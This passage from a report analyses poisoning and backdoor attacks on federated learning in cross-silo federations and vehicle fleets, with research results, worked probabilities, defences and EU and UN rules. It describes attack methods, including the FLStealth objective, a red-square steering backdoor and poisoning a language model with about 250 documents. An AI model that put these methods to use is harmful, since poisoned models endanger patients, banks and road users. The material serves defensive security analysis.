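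Shejwalkar and colleagues extended their conclusion to cross-silo federations, though with less evidence. They simulated 50 organisations that trained on data from many users, some of whom supplied poisoned data. The attacks had almost no effect, whether the hostile users were spread evenly or concentrated in a few organisations. If the organisations were weighted equally, one full of hostile users would make up only 2 per cent of this federation.

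They did not test false updates from organisations because they considered such attacks impractical. An attacker would have to break into a bank or hospital with professionally maintained software and stay there for a long time, or several members would have to risk breaking their contracts. They argued that large data breaches are short-lived and let intruders steal information but not change the infrastructure.

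### Backdoors under realistic conditions in 2026

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (March 2026), Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks under conditions closer to those of real services. They simulated 100 clients with different data, computing speeds and connections, and made 1 to 10 per cent of them hostile. In each round, the server picked ten clients at random and combined updates with a plain average. The researchers measured how often each backdoor worked over the last tenth of training, because a high rate in the final round may be luck.

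When clients were alike, several attacks worked almost every time on many of the datasets. The results were much more mixed when clients differed:

| Data | Attacks that weakened | Attacks that stayed strong |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital discharge records | Model replacement, Neurotoxin, distributed trigger | Rare inputs |
| Shopping records | Model replacement; the distributed trigger was erratic | The distributed trigger at one share of hostile clients, but with a collapse in ordinary accuracy |
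| Small colour photographs | Some attacks became unstable | Several |
| Film reviews and news articles | No general weakening | Several, the strongest with little harm to ordinary accuracy |

In the distributed-trigger attack, each hostile client trains on one part of the trigger, and the parts together set off the backdoor. The rare-input attack made a model mislabel aeroplanes in one airline's colours. Adding hostile clients did not always make a backdoor stronger.

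Chen and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overstated the danger, but that backdoors remain a real threat. They did not publish the exact settings of each attack, and poor settings can make an attack seem weak. They also left out their results for untargeted attacks. They describe the two conditions as differing in how much clients vary, so comparing them doesn't show how much protection random selection gives.

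Their argument about random selection is also too optimistic. They calculate that if a tenth of clients take part in each round, the chance of an attack lasting five rounds in a row is 0.1⁵, or 0.001 per cent. But this is the chance that one particular client is selected five times in a row. If ten of the 100 clients are hostile, at least one takes part in 67 per cent of rounds, and the chance that at least one takes part in each of five consecutive rounds is about 13 per cent.

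### What the software platforms offer

Chen and colleagues also surveyed 14 software platforms for federated learning, nine from industry and five from universities. Only three list a robust aggregation rule. IBM's platform offers Krum, while Flower and Alibaba's FederatedScope offer both Krum and Bulyan. All 14 list at least one method for protecting privacy, such as differential privacy or encryption.

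The survey omits NVIDIA FLARE, which both the national laboratories and the NCI network have used. It also classes Flower as simulation-only, although the laboratories have evaluated it for real training. A platform's feature list doesn't show which features its users switch on, so the number of federations with an active robust rule could be lower or higher than the survey suggests.

Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the complexity and cost of robust rules. Choosing a rule may also be hard. *Defending federated learning against adversarial attacks* (2026), a review of research from 2023 to 2025, names the lack of standard benchmarks as a key obstacle, along with poor performance in large systems and when participants' data differ.

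### One hostile member among a few

The protection from random selection disappears when every member takes part in every round. The table compares the two studies with federations of the sizes described above, assuming all clients have equal weight.

| Setting | Hostile share of an average round (%) | Rounds with at least one hostile client (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST test, 0.01% of clients hostile | 0.01 | 0.4 |
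| FEMNIST test, 0.1% hostile | 0.1 | 5 |
| 2026 tests, 1 of 100 clients hostile | 1 | 10 |
| 2026 tests, 10 of 100 hostile | 10 | 67 |
| One of 13 banks | 8 | 100 |
| One of 4 cancer centres | 25 | 100 |
| One of 3 laboratories | 33 | 100 |

A cap on update length also helps less in a small federation. If all updates have the same length, the honest ones point in the same direction and one of 13 banks reverses its update, the model still makes 11/13, or 85 per cent, of its normal progress in that round. If one of three laboratories does the same, the model makes only a third. Real honest updates differ in direction, so the loss could be greater. Replacing the average with a robust rule can also guarantee less for the laboratories than for the banks, because the lower limit on the robustness coefficient is 1 for one attacker among three members, compared with 1/11 for one among 13.

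The experiments behind the 2022 conclusion about untargeted attacks therefore don't show that it holds for three or four organisations. For groups that small, the conclusion depends on the separate claim that nobody will take control of a member. The 2026 results are more relevant, since ten hostile clients among 100 have about the same average share as one bank among 13. An attacker inside a bank would also take part in every round, leaving honest clients no time to overwrite a backdoor between rounds.

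Small federations also have an advantage, because they produce few enough updates to check individually. The laboratories' test run produced only 24, three in each of eight rounds. Staff could keep every update, measure its effect on held-out text and trace a harmful one to the laboratory that sent it. These checks would expose crude sabotage, but probably not a backdoor with a secret trigger. Secure aggregation or homomorphic encryption would prevent them unless the members agreed to reveal updates during an investigation.

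### Stolen accounts, suppliers and poisoned text

A contract can deter a member from cheating, but it doesn't bind an intruder who uses the member's account. Such an intruder might not have to stay undetected for long, contrary to what Shejwalkar and colleagues assume. The laboratories' run took 28 hours, so a break-in lasting little more than a day could cover all eight rounds. An attacker who planted a backdoor by model replacement might need only the last round, because no honest training would follow to overwrite the backdoor.

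Professional maintenance makes a break-in harder, but federated learning can add new points of entry. Carlson notes that the laboratories' FLARE clients run on login nodes, the machines through which users enter a computing cluster, and share memory there with other users. Ordinary access controls should keep those users away from the client software, but an attacker with a stolen administrator's account would bypass these controls.

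Suppliers can affect every member at once, through a tampered release of the federated learning software or the model that members start from. A backdoor already in a downloaded language model would not appear in any update, because updates contain only changes to the model. Contracts between members do little about either danger. Checking the software's signature would help against tampering, and testing the starting model might reveal a backdoor.

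When members train a language model together, outsiders could also poison the text that members collect from public sources. The laboratories' test used papers from a public repository, and each laboratory had about 41,500 examples. In experiments on language models by Souly and colleagues, about 250 poisoned documents were enough for an attack to succeed, which would be 0.6 per cent of one laboratory's share. The number might differ for a model that had already gone through most of its training, and the repository's moderators might reject some of the documents. An attacker could still attempt this without breaking into a laboratory or violating a contract.

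Audits could cover some of these gaps, depending on what auditors examine. *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance* asks hospitals to collect documents including records of who holds which role, files that set permissions and privacy protections, and notebooks with test results. An auditor could use these to find an unauthorised administrator or a missing privacy filter, but would have to examine the training data, which each member keeps to itself, to find a few hundred poisoned documents.

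Contracts and professional maintenance probably make deliberate sabotage by a member rare, but they are weaker evidence that intruders, compromised suppliers and poisoned text are rare. Neither study tested false updates from one member of a small federation.

### No confirmed case

A web search found no confirmed poisoning attack on a deployed federation, but it may have missed cases because it used only one query and did not cover databases of AI incidents. *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, a chapter by Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues, is described as covering examples from healthcare, finance, connected devices and autonomous vehicles. These come from academic research as well as documented incidents, so the title is not evidence of a confirmed attack.

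The lack of known cases fits the sceptics' view that attackers have easier ways to make money. But few federations of organisations have run for long on real data, so there could easily be no known cases even if attacks were fairly common. Suppose ten federations had each run for two years, and each had a 5 per cent chance per year of being poisoned. The chance of no attack would be 36 per cent. If only one attack in five became public, the chance of no publicly known attack would be 82 per cent.

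Many attacks could go unnoticed. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves point out that a service provider has no reliable benchmark for its own application. If poisoning reduced a model's accuracy from 85 to 80 per cent, the provider might believe 80 was the best it could achieve. A backdoor could stay hidden until somebody used its trigger. Victims also have reasons to keep quiet, especially if they handle patient records or classified data. ByteDance confirmed its intern's sabotage only after posts about it had spread on social media.

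### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, mentions poisoning. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the system must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate its training data or pre-trained components. The article also covers adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't prescribe robust aggregation or any other technique.

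The Act uses "model poisoning" to mean tampering with pre-trained components, whereas research on federated learning uses it to mean sending false updates. Article 15's general duty of resilience could cover false updates, although the article does not name them. An attacker using a stolen account would clearly be an unauthorised third party under that duty. A hostile member is harder to classify, because the federation has authorised it to send updates.

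Whether Article 15 applies depends on what the model is for. Clinical decision support counts as high-risk, according to *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance*. A fraud model such as Swift's may not, because the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The original timetable applied the duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, so a federation has to check which date now applies to its system.

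A US Justice Department rule restricts certain foreign countries' access to large collections of Americans' sensitive data, including genetic data. The rule affects who may join a federation, although it concerns confidentiality rather than poisoning. It also covers individuals who live in one of those countries or work for an organisation there, which gives hospitals a legal reason to vet the people who hold roles in the network.

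## Federated learning in vehicles

Carmakers can use federated learning in two ways. In on-board training, each vehicle is a client that trains on its own recordings and sends a model update. In regional training, vehicles upload their recordings to a data centre in the same country or region, and the data centres are the clients. On-board training is cross-device, like training a phone keyboard. Regional training is cross-silo, although one company may control all the data centres.

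### What was in use by 2026

NVIDIA's *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training* (2024) describes a system that had been in production for over a year by October 2024. It has two clients and a server in Japan, and it combines sensor data from China and the United States. Data protection laws limit what the company can move across borders, and a separate model for each country would need separate approvals. About 30 data scientists used the system and had released a dozen models, including ones that detect traffic lights and road signs or predict how other vehicles will move. NVIDIA did not say whether customers' cars use them.

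The server in this system takes an update from only one client at a time, so it cannot use robust aggregation, which requires comparing updates from several clients. No robust aggregation rule would work with two clients anyway. Security therefore depends on access controls and on testing the model after each client's turn. An outside company manages the private cloud that holds some of the training data, so its staff are also potential insider attackers.

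On-board training is still mostly at the research stage. Solooki writes in *From Pilot to Production* that most federated learning in transport remains in pilot stages, although Solooki's employer sells software for moving projects beyond that stage. *Always Evolving* (2026) reviewed 61 studies of federated and reinforcement learning on industrial embedded systems. Of these, 66 per cent used simulations and only 18 per cent involved deployment on hardware.

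NeuroVision AI Tech says its system VehicleVision runs in thousands of vehicles, according to the programme of an event held by NVIDIA (2025). VehicleVision describes the surroundings to passengers, especially blind ones, and does not drive the car.

Much of the public research on driving itself involves Zenseact, a Swedish developer of driving software. AI Sweden's *Federated Fleet Learning* describes experiments that draw on the development fleet of Zenseact and Volvo Cars. Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, funded that work until June 2026, according to its own *Federated Fleet Learning*. Vinnova's *DART2* (2026) describes a project that runs until June 2027 and is still evaluating NVIDIA FLARE for autonomous vehicles in cross-silo settings. WardsAuto reports that Hyundai instead plans to process its fleet's driving data centrally, in a 100-megawatt data centre that can house over 50,000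 graphics processors.

### From a vehicle to the global model

With millions of vehicles, a carmaker might combine updates in tiers. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards Resilient Federated Learning in CyberEdge Networks*, describe grouping clients by location, by computing power or by how similar their data are. An update then passes through these stages:

1. A vehicle downloads the global model, trains it on its own recordings and computes an update.
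2. It sends the update to a regional server, directly or through a computer at the roadside.
3. The regional server combines the updates from its area into one.
4. A national server combines the regional results into a new global model.

At the first stage, the vehicle's owner has physical access to the client for years. The owner could replace the training software, but supplying false labels would be easier, since some systems would ask drivers to label what the camera saw. Malware could do the same without the owner's knowledge.

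A vehicle's connection to a roadside computer may last only seconds. At 10 megabits per second, sending a 43-megabyte update for ResNet-18, a common image model, takes about 34 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 500 metres. An update for MobileNet-V3, a smaller model, takes about 5 seconds, or 65 metres. Vehicles with large models may have to wait until they are parked, and their updates are then based on an old version of the global model. A server that accepts late updates has to tolerate larger differences between honest vehicles' updates, which makes an attacker's updates harder to detect.

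Vehicles also move between regions. A regional server may encounter a car only once, so it has no record of the car's past behaviour unless other servers share theirs. Sharing records would help to detect attackers, but could also reveal where people drive.

One attacker may also pose as several vehicles. Vehicles can sign the safety messages they exchange with short-lived certificates, or pseudonyms, which prevent outsiders from tracking a car. A car that holds several certificates valid at the same time could send an update under each. The server needs a way to count each car only once per round without learning who owns it.

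### Three bad vehicles in a small region

Suppose 2,000 vehicles, spread evenly over 400 regions, take part in a round. In one region, three of the five vehicles are hostile, or one hostile car is posing as three of them. Honest vehicles send +1 for some parameter and hostile ones send −1.

| Regional rule | National rule | Result in that region | National result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | −0.2 | 0.997 |
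| Median | Average | −1 | 0.995 |
| Average | Median | −0.2 | 1 |

The three malicious vehicles reverse their region's result but barely affect the national one. The attack matters if cars in that region use a regional model, for example one adapted to local roads. The national median excludes the region's result, including the contributions of its two honest vehicles.

Tiers can also help an attacker. If the servers at both tiers use the median, an attacker with three vehicles in each of 201 regions controls the national result with 603 vehicles, or 30 per cent of the total. With a single median over all 2,000 vehicles, the attacker would need more than half of them.

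A hostile regional server can disrupt training without any hostile vehicles. If the national server weights regions by the number of vehicles they report, a regional server that reports 2,000 vehicles instead of five gets half of the total weight. By sending −1, it would cancel the honest contributions of the whole country. The national server can prevent this by capping each region's weight, or by requesting the signed updates of a few randomly chosen vehicles and checking that the regional server included them.

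### Attacks on predicted paths

*Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Garg, Jönsson and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on a model that predicts a car's path, as 17 points in space, from a camera image. The experiments used about 80,000 images that Zenseact recorded in 14 European countries. Four of 40 simulated vehicles were hostile, and the server picked ten vehicles in each of 30 rounds. Every vehicle received 60 new images per round, because a real car may have to delete old recordings to make room.

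Their untargeted attack, FLStealth, trains two models in each hostile vehicle. One is an honest model with parameters θ_H. The other has parameters θ_B, which the attacker chooses to minimise

−κ ℓ(θ_B) + MSE(θ_H, θ_B)

where ℓ is the prediction error and MSE is the mean squared difference between the two models' parameters. The first part makes the predictions worse, and the second keeps the false model close to the honest one. A smaller κ makes the attack weaker but harder to detect.

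The table shows the average prediction error over the last ten rounds, so lower numbers are better. In the false-target attack, hostile vehicles multiply the correct path by −100 before training.

| Defence | No attack | False targets | FLStealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | 7.92 | 342 billion |
| Trimmed mean | 3.16 | 4.02 | 3.3 million |
| FLTrust | 3.04 | 3.62 | 484 |
| Krum | 3.56 | 3.38 | 5.42 |
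| Multi-Krum | 3.46 | 3.45 | 4.69 |
| Loss-function-based rejection | 3.06 | 3.06 | 42.5 |
| Loss Defence | 3.03 | 3.07 | 3.03 |
| LossFusion | 2.99 | 3.04 | 3.09 |

The last three defences use driving images held by the server. Loss Defence tests each vehicle's model separately, while loss-function-based rejection tests the combined model with and without each vehicle. If two false updates partly cancel each other, removing only one makes the combined model worse, so the server may keep both attackers and remove honest vehicles instead. LossFusion runs both methods and keeps the model with the lower error.

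Each figure is an average over ten runs, so a huge number does not mean that every run failed. One run with an error of 33 million would be enough to produce the result for the trimmed mean. Garg and colleagues observed that the attack rarely got past loss-function-based rejection. The random choice of vehicles also matters, because the trimmed mean removed only two updates from each end and about 4 per cent of rounds include three or four hostile vehicles. Roughly 72 per cent of 30-round runs include at least one such round.

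The success of Loss Defence may be hard to repeat on the road because the researchers divided the images among the vehicles at random. This gave all vehicles similar data, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic.

#### A red square that turns the car

The Off-Track Attack is a backdoor. Hostile vehicles add a red square, a tenth of the image's height, to 30 per cent of their training images and change the last five points of the path so that the car turns right.

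| Defence | Error on ordinary images | Error with the red square |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.19 | 3.52 |
| FLTrust | 3.01 | 3.40 |
| Loss Defence | 2.99 | 3.18 |
| LossFusion | 3.08 | 3.28 |
| Multi-Krum | 3.24 | 3.30 |

Without a defence, the square raised the average error by only 0.33, but this average covers all 17 points. If the whole increase came from the five altered points, each would be off by about 1.1 more. Multi-Krum nearly removed the difference, but the researchers could still see the planted behaviour in individual predictions. They also photographed a person on a road in Singapore showing the square on a computer screen. The model, trained with LossFusion, predicted a path to the right, away from the intended direction. The researchers did not report how often the square caused a turn, so the study shows that the backdoor can work but not how reliably.

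### Why a path differs from a class

A classifier chooses from a fixed list, so at worst it gets every answer wrong. The error in a predicted path has no upper limit, which is why the errors in Garg's experiments could reach billions. The car's software can reject paths that no car could follow, but this check wouldn't catch a path that drifts half a metre into the next lane.

The loss function determines how much harm false training targets can do. Suppose the correct position is 1 metre to the right, the model predicts 0.8, and an attacker changes the target to −100. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is the difference between prediction and target. The correct target gives a gradient of size 0.2 and the false one 100.8, about 500 times as large. If the loss is the absolute error, as in Garg's experiments, both gradients have size 1. The absolute error therefore limits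 the effect of false targets but not of model poisoning, which probably explains why multiplying the paths by −100 did far less damage than FLStealth.

The defender also has fewer clues when a model predicts a path instead of a class. A classifier has one output for each class, and changing labels from "ice" to "dry" mainly affects the parameters connected to those two outputs. A path of 17 points in three dimensions needs 51 outputs, and any training image can affect all of them. The defender must also decide how large an error in the path counts as a failure, which isn't necessary for a classifier.

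### Road surfaces, signs and false messages

A car that recognises a wet road from its camera can slow down before it gets there. Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *Safeguarding Federated Learning-based Road Condition Classification*, studied attackers who relabel dangerous surfaces as safe ones. Ordinary accuracy treats all errors alike, so they ordered the classes from dry to ice by danger and gave each error the weight

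(e/2)^|i − j|

where i and j are the positions of the correct and predicted classes, and e is about 2.718. Mistaking a wet road for a dry one, one step away, has a weight of 1.4. Mistaking ice for a dry road, five steps away, has a weight of 4.6. The weights do not come from accident data. They are also the same in both directions, so mistaking a dry road for ice counts as much as the more dangerous opposite error.

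*FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) simulated 100 vehicles, 30 of them hostile, over 60 rounds with 20 vehicles taking part in each. The images came from cameras on real vehicles. The table shows the hostile vehicles' effect on one image model under plain averaging.

| Surface and false label | Recognised correctly, before and after attack (%) | Mistaken for the false label, before and after attack (%) |
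|---|---|---|
| Water labelled dry | 72.3 → 44.9 | 5.8 → 30.9 |
| Gravel labelled asphalt | 82.2 → 35.5 | 3.1 → 44.1 |
| Very uneven labelled smooth | 67.9 → 46.7 | 9.9 → 50.3 |

The attack used only data poisoning, but hostile vehicles made up 30 per cent of the federation, which would be 300,000 cars in a fleet of a million.

FedTrident's defence first looks for the two classes whose output parameters change most and in the most inconsistent directions. It then divides the vehicles into two groups by their changes to those parameters and discards the group whose updates are more alike. On average, it beat the best other defence by 9.49 per cent in recognising the targeted surface and by 4.47 per cent in limiting the planted error. Because it always forms two groups, it may discard honest vehicles when a round has no attackers.

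In research on road signs, Liu and Papadimitratos describe a similar method called LFGuard, which tests the output layer of each vehicle's model with a separate classifier. The method requires trusted images that represent the whole fleet.

Federated models can also detect attacks on the vehicles' own network. *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Demir, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) simulated 94 vehicles that learned to recognise a flood of messages meant to overload their communications. Each vehicle averaged its model with its neighbours' models, without a server. The attacker planted a backdoor that made the model accept hostile messages containing a particular false position.

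Poisoning a tenth of a vehicle's data made the backdoor work 94 per cent of the time when the vehicle trained alone. When vehicles trained together, attacking ten of them raised the average success rate to barely above 20 per cent, and the attacker had to poison 70 to reach 90 per cent. Training together therefore helped considerably when few vehicles were attacked. However, the detector was weak even without poisoning, missing 23 per cent of hostile messages when a vehicle trained alone.

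### Defences that suit a fleet

A carmaker can build a secret key into a protected chip in each vehicle and accept only updates signed with such a key. This makes false identities hard to create, because each one requires a real car or a stolen key. A valid signature doesn't prove that the labels are correct or that the camera saw a real road. The server should also give vehicles equal weight, as FedTrident does, so that a car can't gain influence by reporting more data than it has.

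Signed updates make it possible to keep a reputation rating for each car. In FedTrident, a vehicle starts at 0.80 and gains 0.05 each time its update passes, up to a maximum of 1. It loses 0.15 for a first detected attack, 0.30 for a second in a row and 0.45 for a third. A new vehicle is therefore excluded after three detections in a row, which would take about 15 rounds if the server picks a fifth of the fleet each time. An attacker who sends three honest updates after each detected attack regains the 0.15 it lost and can continue indefinitely. Ratings also require someone to link a car's updates across rounds, even though its certificates may expire within minutes or hours.

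When FedTrident excludes a vehicle, it subtracts that vehicle's past contributions from the global model. This only approximately removes the vehicle's influence, because honest vehicles have since trained on a model that included those contributions.

Testing a model on trusted driving data can reveal many faults before release, if the data cover night, snow and other rare conditions. The carmaker can then release the model in stages, perhaps first running it alongside the old one without letting it control the car, then activating it in a small part of the fleet. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 40 kilometres a day, and the model makes a serious error once every 10,000 kilometres. The carmaker should see about four errors on the first day, with a 2 per cent chance of seeing none. An error that occurs once every million kilometres would take 25 days to appear, on average, and a backdoor may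 not appear until somebody shows a car the trigger.

If a problem appears, the carmaker can return the fleet to the previous model. That model may contain the same backdoor if the attacker took part in earlier rounds, so the carmaker has to keep several old versions and test them too. On-board training makes staged release harder, because every participating car receives each new global model. The car can keep this training copy separate from the model that controls the car, and replace the controlling model only after a tested release.

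### From a wrong prediction to an accident

None of these attack studies involved a poisoned model driving a car. An attack could cause an accident only if the wrong prediction reached the software that controls speed or steering and neither other sensors nor the driver corrected it in time. In the road-surface experiment, the model mistook water for a dry road in 31 per cent of images. If the car used the majority prediction from five images, and the errors were independent, it would make this mistake 17 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent without the attack. Successive images of the same puddle look alike, so a majority would probably help less than this calculation suggests. The car might also detect wheel slip and brake more gently, but possibly too late.

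UN Regulations 155 and 156 set rules for vehicle makers in countries that apply them. In the European Union, they have covered all new cars since July 2024. The United States does not apply them.

Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to run a cybersecurity management system, which an approval authority must certify. The carmaker has to assess risks throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers, and show that it has dealt with them. It must also monitor vehicles for attacks, respond to them and report to the authority at least once a year. The regulation's list of threats includes attacks on the servers that support vehicles and an attacker posing as many vehicles. A carmaker that used on-board training would have to consider both, but the regulation does not specify an aggregation rule.

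Regulation 156 covers software updates, including a new driving model sent to cars. The carmaker must record which software each type of vehicle uses, protect updates from tampering, and check whether an update affects anything the authority has approved. If a wireless update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. A poisoned model can install without any fault, so this requirement would not apply, and the carmaker has to find the problem through its own tests or monitoring.
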